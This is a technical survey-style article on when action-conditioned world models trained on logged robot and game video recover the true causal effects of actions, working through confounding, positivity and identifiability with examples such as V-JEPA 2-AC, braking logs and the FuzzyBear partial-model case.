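# Causal identifiability of action-conditioned world models learned from logged video

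## What the model is asked to predict, and when logs can answer

An action-conditioned world model learns to predict what a camera or other sensor will observe next, given past observations and a candidate action. Engineers use such models to choose actions for robots, by predicting the results of several actions and taking the best one, and to test a control policy without running it on a real machine. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives the textbook definition, a probability distribution p(o′ | h, a) over the next observation o′, given the current action a and the history h of past observations and actions that the model receives as input.

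Most of these models learn from logs, which are recordings in which a demonstrator (a person or an automatic controller) chose the actions. A model that fits the logs well has learned which outcomes accompanied each action. Planning requires predicting which outcomes an action would cause if the planner chose it. These can differ because the demonstrator may have acted for reasons the camera did not capture. An action's effect is identifiable when the logs and some stated assumptions together determine it uniquely.

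The theory is much older than robot video. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), the idea of setting a variable by force comes from 1940s econometrics, and the idea of a potential outcome comes from Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments.

### How such a model works

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a typical example, V-JEPA 2-AC. They first trained an encoder, a network that turns an image into a grid of numerical features, on internet video. They then kept it fixed and trained a predictor, a second network with about 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings in which people steered a tabletop robot arm by remote control. Each training clip has 16 frames, four per second. Each frame comes with seven numbers for the position, orientation and grip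 of the robot's hand, and the action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor takes the features, hand states and actions up to frame k and predicts the features of frame k+1.

Training minimises the absolute difference between the predicted features and the features that the encoder computes from the real next frame:

loss = average over k of | predictor(actions, hand states, features up to k) − encoder(frame k+1) |

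Another loss term feeds the predictor's output back into it and scores the resulting prediction two steps ahead. The loss includes no reward, task description, or label for success or failure.

The user supplies a photograph of the goal. The planner draws candidate action sequences at random, runs each through the predictor, and scores it by the distance between the predicted features and the features of the goal photograph. It keeps the candidates with the smallest distances, draws new ones around them, and repeats, a search called the cross-entropy method. The robot executes the first action of the best plan, the camera takes a new frame, and planning starts again. With 800 candidates and ten rounds of refinement, computing one action took 16 seconds. In two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, the arm reached its target position in every trial, picked up and placed a cup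 in 80% of trials, and grasped a box in 25%.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) follows the same plan with only 15 million parameters and trains the encoder and predictor together. Under joint training, an encoder that maps every image to the same point makes prediction trivially perfect. To prevent this, the loss combines the squared prediction error with a term that pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution.

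An absolute-error loss pushes each predicted feature towards the median of what followed the given action in the logs, and a squared-error loss pushes it towards the mean. Neither loss depends on whether the action caused what followed. At planning time, however, the search feeds in actions that no demonstrator chose in the current situation and uses the output as a forecast of their effects.

### Observing an action and imposing one

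Suppose an operator steers a robot arm that tilts an opaque mug over a bowl. The log holds camera frames and actions. The amount of water in the mug is part of the hidden state, which the frames show only in part, perhaps through the way the arm sagged during the lift. The operator's rule for choosing actions, which may include some randomness, is the behaviour policy. Two quantities now need separate names:

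- The observational conditional, p(y | h, a), is how often outcome y followed action a at history h in the logs.
- The interventional distribution, p(y | h, do(a)), is how often y would follow if someone imposed a, whatever the demonstrator's reasons.

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, define do(a) as forcing a variable to a value regardless of the value it would otherwise have taken. In their formalism, every variable has a function that computes it from its causes. The do-operator replaces the action's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged, just as a planner replaces the demonstrator's way of choosing actions with an action of its own.

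*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) draws the causes in robot manipulation as a graph of arrows. The hidden state, the history and the action each point to the outcome. The hidden state also points to the history (the water affected how the arm moved earlier), and the history points to the action, because the operator reacts to what has happened. No arrow runs from the hidden state to the action, so the graph fits an operator who works from the same camera feed as the model.

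Now suppose the operator filled the mug, and tilts more slowly when it is full. That adds an arrow from the hidden state to the action, and the water becomes a hidden confounder: a variable missing from the history that influenced both the action and the outcome. In both graphs do(a) cuts every arrow into the action. What the cut changes is easiest to see with u standing for the hidden state:

p(y | h, a) = Σᵤ p(y | h, a, u) · p(u | h, a)

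p(y | h, do(a)) = Σᵤ p(y | h, a, u) · p(u | h)

The physics, p(y | h, a, u), is identical on both lines, and only the weights on the possible hidden states differ. Without the extra arrow, the history accounts for every link between the water and the operator's choice, so p(u | h, a) = p(u | h) and the lines agree. This step is the core of the proof that Yang and colleagues give. With the arrow, a fast tilt is evidence that the mug is nearly empty. Logged fast tilts come mostly from nearly empty mugs, so a model trained on them will predict few spills. That prediction is too low when a planner chooses the fast tilt for reasons unrelated to the water level, because the mug is then no more likely to be nearly empty.

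So partial observability alone is not confounding, as Yang and colleagues state explicitly. A model can give the right odds of a spill even when the amount of water is quite uncertain. An operator's reasons for acting can also be missing from the history without causing bias. Assran and colleagues trained without task descriptions, even though an operator's task affects the operator's actions. If the task affects the cup only through the movements of the arm, leaving it out of the history causes no bias.

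A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the two quantities can differ. Patients' ages are rescaled and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A physician gives treatment 0 to everyone at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ, so treatment 0 is never worse. If Δ is 0.1 and the records omit age, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. If the whole population received the same treatment, the rate would be 40% under treatment 0 and 30% under treatment 1. The ranking in the records is therefore reversed, and adding more patients to them would not correct it.

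Plans with several actions raise a further difficulty, even without a hidden confounder. Suppose the operator tightens the grip when the mug starts to slip. Logged clips with a tightened grip at step two will then often show a slip at step one. A video model that takes the whole action sequence as input before it generates the first frame can learn to predict the slip from the later action. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids this because its predictor uses only present and earlier inputs at each step. Multiplying one-step distributions in time order gives the correct distribution for an imposed action sequence, provided that each one-step conditional is interventional.

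Planning for the best expected result requires only the interventional distribution. Determining whether a different tilt would have prevented a particular spill is a counterfactual question and requires more. Yang and colleagues show that logs can at most identify the distribution of futures for each action separately, which does not determine how often switching actions would help or harm in the same situation.

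### When the logs fix the answer

*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) defines a causal quantity as identifiable if it is constant across all the candidate worlds that produce the same observational distribution. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two worlds that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of logs, but give different values for that quantity under an intervention.

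In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) constructs two worlds with the same single history and two actions, 0 and 1. In both worlds, the demonstrator always takes action 0, and outcome 0 always follows. Action 1 would lead to outcome 0 in the first world and outcome 1 in the second, so the probability of outcome 1 under do(1) is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Logs of any length are the same in both worlds, so no architecture can tell the worlds apart from the logs. Yu also constructs a pair in which the demonstrator takes both actions, but a hidden confounder prevents the logs from identifying the actions' effects.

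Three conditions together rule out such pairs. Write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow if someone imposed action a.

- Consistency: whenever the demonstrator took action a, the recorded outcome is Y(a).
- Conditional exchangeability: given the history, the action taken carries no information about what each action would have led to.
- Positivity: the demonstrator took every action of interest with non-zero probability at every history of interest. (For continuous actions, read probability density.)

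The equality then takes two lines:

p(y | h, do(a)) = P(Y(a) = y | h) = P(Y(a) = y | h, A = a), by exchangeability

= P(Y = y | h, A = a) = p(y | h, a), by consistency

Positivity guarantees that the event A = a occurs at h, without which the right-hand side has no meaning.

Consistency can fail in V-JEPA 2-AC because the model is trained on measured movements, while the planner issues commands. Assran and colleagues computed the training actions afterwards from the recorded displacements of the hand. If the hand pushes against a heavy box and stalls, the log contains a small action, whatever the operator commanded. A model can therefore predict what follows a measured five-centimetre movement correctly and still be wrong about what follows a command to move five centimetres. In their robot tests, the controller waited for each movement to finish before the next command. This probably narrows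 the gap between commanded and measured movement, but it cannot close it when something blocks the arm.

Exchangeability is the condition that cannot be confirmed from logs, because they never contain the outcomes of actions not taken. It also depends on the model's inputs, which may omit information in the log. The LeWorldModel predictor gets three frames of history in two of its tasks and a single frame in a navigation task. If a demonstrator in the navigation task reacted to speed, which a single frame does not show, speed would be a hidden confounder for the model even though it could be computed from the full recording. A longer history would fix that case, but it would not reveal the water in the mug.

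When planning, Assran and colleagues capped each candidate movement at roughly 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in training. The cap is a sensible precaution against violating positivity, but positivity must hold for each history, and a movement that is common overall may never have occurred with the hand next to a full mug.

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that all three conditions hold for fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots, provided that the logged history includes all the information the controller had and every action was recorded. They think such cases are less common than the recent literature implies. Exchangeability holds by construction when a scripted controller uses only inputs that the model also receives. It may well fail when a person operates the robot while standing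 beside it, because that person can see things the model can't, such as what is behind the gripper.

Researchers who train these models mostly address identifiability in a sentence. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), a paper on planning with video models, assumes standard identifiability conditions so that the learned conditional equals the interventional one. Assuming these conditions does not show that a particular set of recordings satisfies them. *CAER* (2026), which weights training by how strongly each part of a predicted video depends on the action, describes its contrast as predictive, not interventional.

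### State, effect and training error

Discussions of world models often conflate three questions: whether a model recovers the state of the world from pixels, whether the logs determine the effects of actions, and whether training on finite data finds the effects that the logs determine.

Recovering the state is itself difficult. *CausalWAM* (2026) notes that matching the distribution of recorded observations and actions does not by itself determine the full latent state or a unique encoder. In V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, a single camera image did not determine the direction of the action axes when the robot's base was out of view, so the researchers tried camera positions by hand until one worked. Action effects can still be identifiable when the state is uncertain, as with the operator who shares the model's camera feed. Even if an encoder captures the state perfectly, an action's effects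 may not be identifiable if the demonstrator never tried that action. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the general point that a state good enough to predict recorded transitions need not support predictions about alternative actions unless further assumptions or interventions constrain the dynamics.

More data and larger networks reduce training error. Yu excludes this error by assuming that the model class contains the true conditional and that optimisation finds it exactly, and non-identifiability remains under those assumptions. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales the V-JEPA 2-AC approach from a small training set to a large mixture of robot demonstrations. The larger mixture should reduce estimation error, and it may also improve positivity if its operators had different habits, but it does not address a confounder that is missing from every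 recording.

A result from Maes and colleagues shows that two models can both encode the state accurately yet differ in how well they plan. In TwoRoom, a dot must pass through a door to reach a target. A simple linear readout recovers the dot's position almost perfectly from the features of LeWorldModel (correlation 0.996) and from those of PLDM, an earlier model of the same family, but PLDM plans better. Both models learned from the same 10,000 episodes, which leave the same things undetermined for both, so the gap most likely comes from training or from the planner. Maes and colleagues suspect the Gaussian term, because it fits badly in an environment with so few degrees of freedom.

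## How information hidden from the camera biases learned action effects

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) uses a driving example to explain how a hidden confounder can mislead a learner. Human drivers brake when they notice someone waiting to cross, but the person enters the camera's narrower field of view only after stepping in front of the car. In the recordings, pedestrians therefore tend to appear just after the driver brakes. A robot that learns from these recordings and aims to avoid collisions could conclude that it should never brake.

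Gasse and colleagues give no figures for this case, so these are illustrative. For a given history, a pedestrian is waiting out of view with probability 0.1. The driver brakes with probability 0.9 if the pedestrian is there and 0.1 otherwise. If the pedestrian is there, the probability of a collision is 0.1 when the car brakes and 0.8 when it doesn't. If nobody is there, no collision happens.

The driver brakes in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of such moments, and a pedestrian is present in half of those, so the logged collision rate after braking is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In the other 82% of moments the driver doesn't brake, and a pedestrian is present in about 1.2% of them (0.01/0.82), so the collision rate is about 0.012 × 0.8 ≈ 0.01. If someone imposes the action instead, the pedestrian is present with probability 0.1 either way, and the collision rates are 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with braking and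 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 without.

| Probability of | Braking | Not braking |
|---|---|---|
| a pedestrian, in the logs | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| a collision, in the logs | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| a pedestrian, if someone imposes the action | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| a collision, if someone imposes the action | 0.01 | 0.08 |

In the logs, braking looks five times as dangerous as not braking, when it actually cuts the risk by a factor of eight. This bias arises because the driver reacts sensibly to pedestrians the camera doesn't show. Positivity holds, since the driver sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't, whether or not a pedestrian is present. The driver also avoids most of the collisions that would happen without braking. Only about 1.7% of these moments end in a collision, compared with 8% for a car that never brakes.

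A video model that fits these logs perfectly would generate a pedestrian stepping out in half of its braking futures and in about 1% of the others, as if braking caused pedestrians to step out. This happens because conditioning on the action changes the distribution of the hidden variable from p(u | h) to p(u | h, a), a shift that *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also describes. Here, conditioning on braking raises the probability of a pedestrian from 0.1 to 0.5. The error lasts only until the pedestrian comes into view, because the history then contains the driver's reason for braking.

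### What the size of the bias depends on

A linear example shows which features of the demonstrator matter. Suppose an operator makes a robot push boxes across a table. Let a be the strength of the push, u the weight of the box, and y the distance it moves, each measured relative to its average:

y = βa + γu + noise

a = κu + σζ

Here β is the effect of pushing harder, γ is the effect of weight on distance, and κ is how strongly the operator responds to weight. The term ζ stands for everything else that varies the push, such as an unsteady hand. Both u and ζ have unit variance and are independent of each other and of the noise. The model sees a and y, but has no way to tell how heavy the box is. With unlimited data, a least-squares fit of y on a has the slope

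Cov(a, y) / Var(a) = β + γ · Cov(a, u) / Var(a) = β + γκ / (κ² + σ²)

The second term is the bias. Suppose β = 1, γ = −2, κ = 1 and σ = 0.5, so that a harder push moves a given box farther, a heavier box moves less, and the operator pushes heavy boxes harder. The fitted slope is then 1 − 2/1.25 = −0.6, which has the wrong sign. Harder pushes go with shorter movements in the logs because the operator uses them on heavy boxes.

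More independent variation in the push shrinks the bias, but never to zero as long as the operator responds to weight at all. The slope is 0 at σ = 1, 0.6 at σ = 2, and 0.98 at σ = 10. A stronger response to weight increases the bias until κ = σ. Beyond that point the bias falls, because the operator's pushes vary so widely that each extra unit of force corresponds to a smaller difference in weight.

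Testing on held-out logs won't reveal the problem. On new recordings from the same operator, the biased slope of −0.6 has a mean squared error of 0.8, while the correct causal slope of 1 has an error of 4. Both figures exclude the noise in y, which affects every prediction equally. The biased model predicts better because the push helps to predict the weight when the operator chooses the push. Anyone who selects models by their error on held-out logs will therefore choose the one with the wrong sign.

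### Two worlds with the same log

The calculations so far used the hidden facts, so someone who has only the logs can't repeat them and may be unable to tell whether an action has any effect at all. Yu proves this with two pairs of worlds. One is the pair in which the demonstrator never takes action 1. In the other, the demonstrator takes both actions equally often, but a hidden confounder prevents identification.

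The confounded pair of worlds uses a fair coin, Z, which comes up 0 or 1. The demonstrator sees the coin and copies it, so A = Z, but the history omits the coin. The action determines the outcome in one world (Y = A), and the coin determines it in the other (Y = Z).

In a physical version, an operator presses a button whenever a lamp lights, and a conveyor belt starts at the same moment. In the first world, the button starts the belt. In the second, the lamp's circuit starts the belt, and the button does nothing. If the lamp is out of the camera's view, the recordings from the two worlds are identical, with half showing a press and a moving belt and half showing neither. But if a planner presses the button at a time unrelated to the lamp, the belt starts with probability 1 in the first world and 1/2 in the second.

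Having many examples of every action therefore does not protect against confounding. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning from logs. Many methods in that field, such as conservative Q-learning, lower the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. The paper treats hidden confounding as a separate problem, and in its tests, values learned by conservative Q-learning did not overcome it.

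### What operators know that the recordings omit

Robot operators can often use information that the model lacks. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes an operator who stands in the scene, sees a block directly, and immediately reaches for it with the nearer robot arm, although the block isn't yet in the robot camera's view. In the recording, the operator chooses an arm before the block appears, much as the driver brakes before the pedestrian appears.

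Researchers sometimes deliberately give operators extra information, which improves the demonstrations. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), operators used side views when inserting a plug out of sight of the robot's cameras, and knew each object's mass when sorting by weight on a conveyor. The policy trained on their demonstrations received neither the side views nor the masses. For a world model trained on the same recordings, a mass that the operator knew but the model's input omitted would play the role of u in the box example.

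The recordings used to train V-JEPA 2-AC could introduce similar bias. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how 50 people collected them in homes, offices and laboratories. Each collector moved the robot to a new scene, set up the cameras and steered the arm with virtual-reality hand controllers. The protocol lists the operator appearing in the picture as a common mistake, so operators evidently worked in the same room as the robot. The platform recorded from two outside stereo cameras and a third on the robot's wrist, but V-JEPA 2-AC uses only one outside view, without stereo.

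Depth is a likely hidden confounder in this setting. A person beside the table can judge with two eyes whether a cup is between the gripper's fingers, and will usually close the gripper only when it is. From a single camera, a cup slightly behind the gripper can look much the same. So in the logs, closing the gripper after that history mostly leads to a grasp. A planner that closes it based on the single view would succeed less often than the model predicts.

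The choice of task can also bias learned action effects. Collectors typed in all the tasks they could think of for a scene, and software then picked one at random for each episode. Random selection stops operators from favouring easy tasks, but the list still depends on what the collector knows. Someone who lists "take the sponge out of the drawer" presumably knows that the drawer contains a sponge. If that person rarely opens drawers without such a reason, logged drawer openings will reveal useful objects more often than a planner's would. The task then both guides the arm and carries information about the drawer's contents, so leaving it out of the history can cause bias.

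It is harder to establish how much such information matters in practice. The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), which first collected demonstrations from operators who could see more than the robot, and then 20,000 samples from an operator who saw only the live stream from the robot's onboard camera. Every policy tested did substantially better when trained on the restricted operator's data, even though that operator may push less efficiently overall. This shows that operators act on what they see off camera and that this matters for learning. However, the experiment tested policies that imitate the operator, so it doesn't measure how far off a world model's predictions would be.

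Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They trained critics, networks that estimate how likely an action is to lead to a goal, on simulated demonstrations with a known confounder. In one task, a point moves through a maze with a shortcut across three swamp cells. At every step, each cell is active with probability 0.3, and entering an active cell freezes the point for the rest of the episode. The demonstrator sees which cells are active and waits when necessary, so the recorded shortcut looks safe. A smaller set of demonstrations takes a longer route around the swamp.

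A standard critic learned to prefer the shortcut. The resulting policy never took the detour, which always works, and reached the goal in 34.7% of episodes, close to the 0.7³ = 34.3% chance that all three cells are inactive when the point crosses them. The learner received the point's last four positions, but a longer record wouldn't have helped, because past positions contain no information about the swamp's current state, which changes at random at every step. In a second task, a corridor beside lava where the demonstrator could feel the wind, the standard critic's policy succeeded in about 51% of episodes. Huang and colleagues chose these tasks to make confounding severe, so their results show how much it can harm a learner but provide little evidence of how large its effect is in ordinary robot logs.

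A missing sensor can also hurt performance without any confounding. Juliani and colleagues hid one of 11 measurements, the angle of the thigh joint, from a simulated hopping robot. An agent trained without it scored less than half as high as one that had all 11. That agent learned from its own trials, so no demonstrator's hidden knowledge could bias its data, and its score dropped because it had to act with less information. Confounding adds to this drop when the agent also learns from logs of a demonstrator who had the missing measurement.

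### Models that leave out what the policy saw

A model can introduce confounding even if the log contains everything the demonstrator saw. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies partial models, which predict something useful, such as a reward, without taking in or generating every observation. Engineers build them because generating an image at every step of a plan is slow and difficult. If the demonstrator's later actions depended on observations that the model skips, those observations become confounders.

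In the FuzzyBear example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It then either hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The partial model receives the planned actions, "visit the forest" and "hug", and predicts the reward without representing the bear. The correct average reward for this fixed plan is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

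Now suppose that the agent in the logs mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. Hugs then nearly always earned 1, and the model learns a value close to 1. In detail, with π for the agent's behaviour policy, the model's implicit probability of having met a teddy is

p(teddy | visit, hug) = π(hug | teddy) / [π(hug | teddy) + π(hug | grizzly)]

because the two bears are equally common. If the agent made the right choice 90% of the time, this is 0.9, and the predicted reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

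The mistake lowers the agent's reward when it can also stay at home and earn 0.6. Even an agent that looks at the bear before deciding gets only 0.5 on average from the forest, so staying at home is best, but an agent that plans with the partial model chooses the forest. Rezende and colleagues tested this on data from an agent that visited the forest half the time and then chose correctly with probability 0.9. The partial model predicted a reward above 0.6 for a policy trained inside it, but the policy earned less.

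They also computed what the model would learn from each of 500 randomly generated behaviour policies. The better the policy, the more unrealistically optimistic the partial model became. The same happens in the braking example, where a driver who reacts more reliably to pedestrians leaves logs in which not braking looks even safer.

The effect also appeared in images generated for a simulated three-dimensional maze, where food appeared at random on the left or the right and a trained agent usually went to the correct side. A partial model that received only the agent's actions generated food at the end of its rollouts too often, because the agent's turn revealed where the food was. A corrected model generated food about half the time, which was the correct rate. A video model makes the same kind of error when it infers an early slip of the mug from a later tightening of the grip.

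This bias affects some planners less. MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a partial model, did surprisingly well in these tests. Rezende and colleagues attribute this partly to its value estimate for the first action of a plan. That estimate is correct because the model's input includes the state in which the agent chose that action, and it makes the search less likely to follow the wrong branch.

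The correction works by adding a variable that lies between the agent's state and its action. One choice is the intended action, z. The agent first decides what it intends to do, then usually does it but occasionally takes a random action instead. Once z is known, the executed action carries no further information about the bear. The model learns how often each intention arises, and what follows each combination of intention and executed action. The effect of a fixed action is then an average over intentions:

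p(y | h, do(a)) = Σ_z p(z | h) · p(y | h, z, a)

Suppose the agent intends to hug every teddy and run from every grizzly. It intends to hug half the time. A hug earns 1 when the agent intended one and −0.5 when it intended to run, so the average for an imposed hug is 0.25, which is correct. The planner can also consider a policy that always follows the intention, for which the model correctly predicts 0.5. Both are below 0.6, so the agent stays at home.

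The agent must sometimes act at random. Otherwise, it would never hug after intending to run, and the model couldn't learn what happens when it does. In Rezende and colleagues' tree-search experiments, the agent acted at random 1% of the time.

The method has limits even for artificial agents. The corrected model can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting state, past actions and z. Testing a policy that uses other features of the scene requires collecting new data and retraining. Using the agent's whole internal state as z would be more informative, but the model would then have to generate that state at every step, which brings back much of the difficulty that partial models avoid. Compressing the internal state into a few clusters is easier but may not block all the confounding.

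Human demonstrators present a more basic obstacle because robot logs don't record what the operator intended before acting. Engineers can record an artificial agent's intended action because they wrote the program that computes it.

### Short histories and compressed frames

A video world model that generates every frame and feeds it back as input avoids the FuzzyBear problem if it receives everything the policy used to choose actions. In practice, most such models receive only a limited number of compressed frames, and any information the policy used that is missing from them can again act as a confounder.

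V-JEPA 2-AC trains on four-second clips, which omit anything the operator remembers from before the clip. The first prediction in each clip uses only one frame, so motion is hidden, as speed is in the single-frame navigation task. If operators move the gripper to intercept rolling balls, a model could learn that a ball tends to roll towards the gripper. This particular confounder disappears from the second frame onwards.

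The frame rate can also hide events that influence an action. *V-JEPA 2* treats each quarter-second movement as one action, but according to Khazatsky and colleagues, the robot platform recorded commands 15 times per second, so each action combines nearly four commands. The last of these can be a response to something that happened after the frame at the start of the movement, such as a cup starting to tip. The action then partly reflects the outcome the model is supposed to predict from it.

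The inputs of demonstrator and model are easier to compare in a model of the video game DOOM, because the demonstrator was a program. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play the game, recorded its play, and trained a video model on the recordings. The agent received images of the game, the in-game map and its last 32 actions. The video model receives the last 64 frames and 64 actions, a little over three seconds of play, but not the map.

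If an agent turns left because the map shows a passage there, left turns in its logs will tend to reveal passages. A video model trained on those logs could learn to generate a passage wherever the player turns. Valevski and colleagues recorded the agent throughout its training, starting with random play. Random actions don't depend on the map, so those recordings reduce the bias, as a larger σ does in the box example, but they can't eliminate it when the data also includes skilled play.

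They also varied the length of the history from 1 to 64 frames. Image quality improved a lot at first and then levelled off. The test used recorded play, where the agent's action partly makes up for missing history because it reveals what the agent knew. An action chosen by someone else doesn't reveal this, so a score on recorded play can understate how much a longer history would help a planner.

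Compression can hide information that is on the screen. The DOOM model uses an existing image encoder that reduces each patch of 8 × 8 pixels to four numbers. Valevski and colleagues found that this damages small details, particularly in the bar at the bottom of the screen. If the agent retreats when its health is low, and the compressed features don't preserve the health figure, the model's predictions will make retreating seem more dangerous than it is.

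To improve the picture, they retrained the decoder, which turns features back into pixels. The model still reads the same features, so retraining the decoder can't restore information missing from those features. The loss is probably only partial, since the model keeps track of health and ammunition during play.

### When the bias vanishes

In the box example, the bias is zero if weight doesn't affect the distance (γ = 0) or if the operator doesn't respond to weight (κ = 0). It also disappears if the history reveals the weight. Suppose that earlier frames, perhaps showing how the box moved when the gripper first touched it, reduce the variance of u from 1 to τ². Among recordings with the same history, the fitted slope is then

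β + γκτ² / (κ²τ² + σ²)

With the earlier numbers, a history that explains three quarters of the variance in weight (τ² = 0.25) raises the slope from −0.6 to 0. One that explains 95% raises it to about 0.67, and the slope approaches the true value of 1 as τ² goes to zero.

This requires σ to be greater than zero. If the push depends on weight alone, the bias is γ/κ for any τ² above zero, however informative the history. When the history reveals the weight exactly, the operator's push no longer varies for a given history, so no slope can be fitted. Yu's coin example has the same problem. As Yu points out, adding Z to the history gives the model everything the demonstrator used. This removes the confounding, but the demonstrator always copies the coin, so each history then contains only one action. Positivity therefore fails, and the logs still fit both worlds.

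Gasse and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with a door, two buttons and a light. The light is red 60% of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. If a colour-blind person chooses the buttons, the logs show button A working 60% of the time and button B 40%, and another colour-blind person pressing them would get the same rates. If someone who sees the colour always presses the correct button, the logs show both buttons working every time.

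Researchers can sometimes limit hidden information when they collect the data. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends having the operator work only from the images that the robot records. For example, an operator who needs to see a block before choosing which arm to use then has to turn the robot's camera towards it, so the recording contains the reason for the choice. The restriction also makes it easier to find decisions for which the recorded images give no basis.

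Gasse and colleagues argue that recordings of people playing Atari games meet the condition without any special arrangement, because they find it hard to imagine a player using any information about the machine's internal state other than the game's picture and sound. The model must also receive the sound, and enough history to cover whatever the player remembers. If it does, the observational conditional equals the interventional distribution wherever the players tried the action, and it is the same for every player, so engineers can pool recordings of novices and experts. A player's general knowledge of the game, such as the fixed position of a trap, introduces no bias even if no frame shows it, because the trap is in the same place in every recording and the player's action therefore can't carry any information about where it is.

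## When demonstrators vary their actions too little

A recording can contain everything the demonstrator knew and still not reveal what the actions did. Suppose an operator guides a robot's hand along a line to a mark on a table. Let z be the hand's offset from the mark and a the commanded movement. The hand moves exactly as commanded, so the next offset is z′ = z + a. At every step the operator closes half of the remaining gap, so a = −0.5z. The camera shows both the hand and the mark, so no variable is hidden. At least three equations fit every step of the log:

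| Equation | Meaning | Next offset if z = 1, a = −0.5 | Next offset if z = 1, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z′ = z + a | The hand moves as commanded | 0.5 | 1 |
| z′ = 0.5z | The hand drifts to the mark, and commands do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z′ = −a | The command alone sets the new offset | 0.5 | 0 |

When a planner evaluates leaving the hand where it is, it gets three different forecasts, and the log provides no basis for choosing among them. A chart of the logged actions would not reveal the problem, because it would show movements of different sizes, large ones far from the mark and small ones near it. Conditional action variation is how much the demonstrator's action still varies once the state or history is fixed. It is zero in this log, so positivity fails, as in Yu's example of an action that the demonstrator never takes.

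If the operator's hand shakes a little, so that a = −0.5z + σζ, where ζ is random with unit variance, the log contains slightly different actions at the same offset. With unlimited data, any σ above zero is enough to single out the first equation. If the log has only n steps and random disturbances with standard deviation s also affect the robot's movement, ordinary regression estimates the effect of the action with a standard error of about s/(σ√n). Cutting σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the data needed for the same accuracy by 100.

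### A theorem for linear worlds

In this example the model receives the offset directly, whereas a video model has to work out the state from images. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove when a model can learn both the state and the effects of actions. Their world follows two equations:

z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + ξ_t

x_t = g(z_t)

The vector z holds the d numbers that make up the state. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B describes what the action adds, and ξ is a random disturbance. The observation x is an unknown, possibly very nonlinear function of the state. The theorem assumes that:

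- g is invertible, so each observation corresponds to exactly one state.
- States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the state has the same distribution at every step, with unit variance in every direction.
- The disturbance is Gaussian and independent of the state and the action.

The model has an encoder h and a predictor F. It trains as LeWorldModel does, except that the features must be exactly Gaussian. The theorem requires two quantities, which the paper calls margins, to be positive.

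The representation margin concerns the encoder. Let λ_max be the share of variance that the current state and action predict in the most predictable direction of the state, and λ_min the share in the least predictable one. The margin is λ_min − λ_max². The square appears because a nonlinear feature of the state, such as the square of a coordinate, is less predictable than the coordinate itself. If the most predictable direction is 60% predictable, its nonlinear features are at most 36% predictable. If another direction is only 30% predictable, the margin is negative, and the encoder might do better by replacing that direction with a nonlinear feature of the most predictable one. If all directions are equally predictable, the margin is always positive.

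The action-variation margin is the variance of the action, given the state, in the direction where the action varies least. The margin is zero if an operator varies how far the hand moves forward but always chooses its sideways motion by a fixed rule based on the state.

If both margins are positive, Theorem 1 states that every model with the lowest possible loss satisfies

h(g(z)) = Qz and F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

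where y stands for the features and Q is a rotation or reflection. The model may describe the state in rotated coordinates, but it predicts the correct average result of every action in every state.

The proof starts with the encoder. Under squared error, the best predictor outputs the average of the next features, so minimising the loss means choosing features whose next values are as predictable as possible. The proof then uses Hermite polynomials to split each feature into linear, quadratic and higher-order parts, which are uncorrelated when the variables are Gaussian. A positive representation margin makes every linear part more predictable than any nonlinear part, so the best encoder is linear. A linear encoder that keeps the features Gaussian with unit variance can only rotate or reflect the state. This determines the predictor for the states and actions in the logs. Action variation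 then extends the result to all other actions, because a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction covers every combination of state and action.

### Small errors on the logs and large errors elsewhere

Real training stops short of the lowest possible loss. By Theorem 3, for any δ above zero, some predictor has an average squared error on the logs only δ above the minimum, but on other actions its error is δ divided by the action-variation margin. These other actions are the demonstrator's average action in each state plus random noise with unit variance in every direction.

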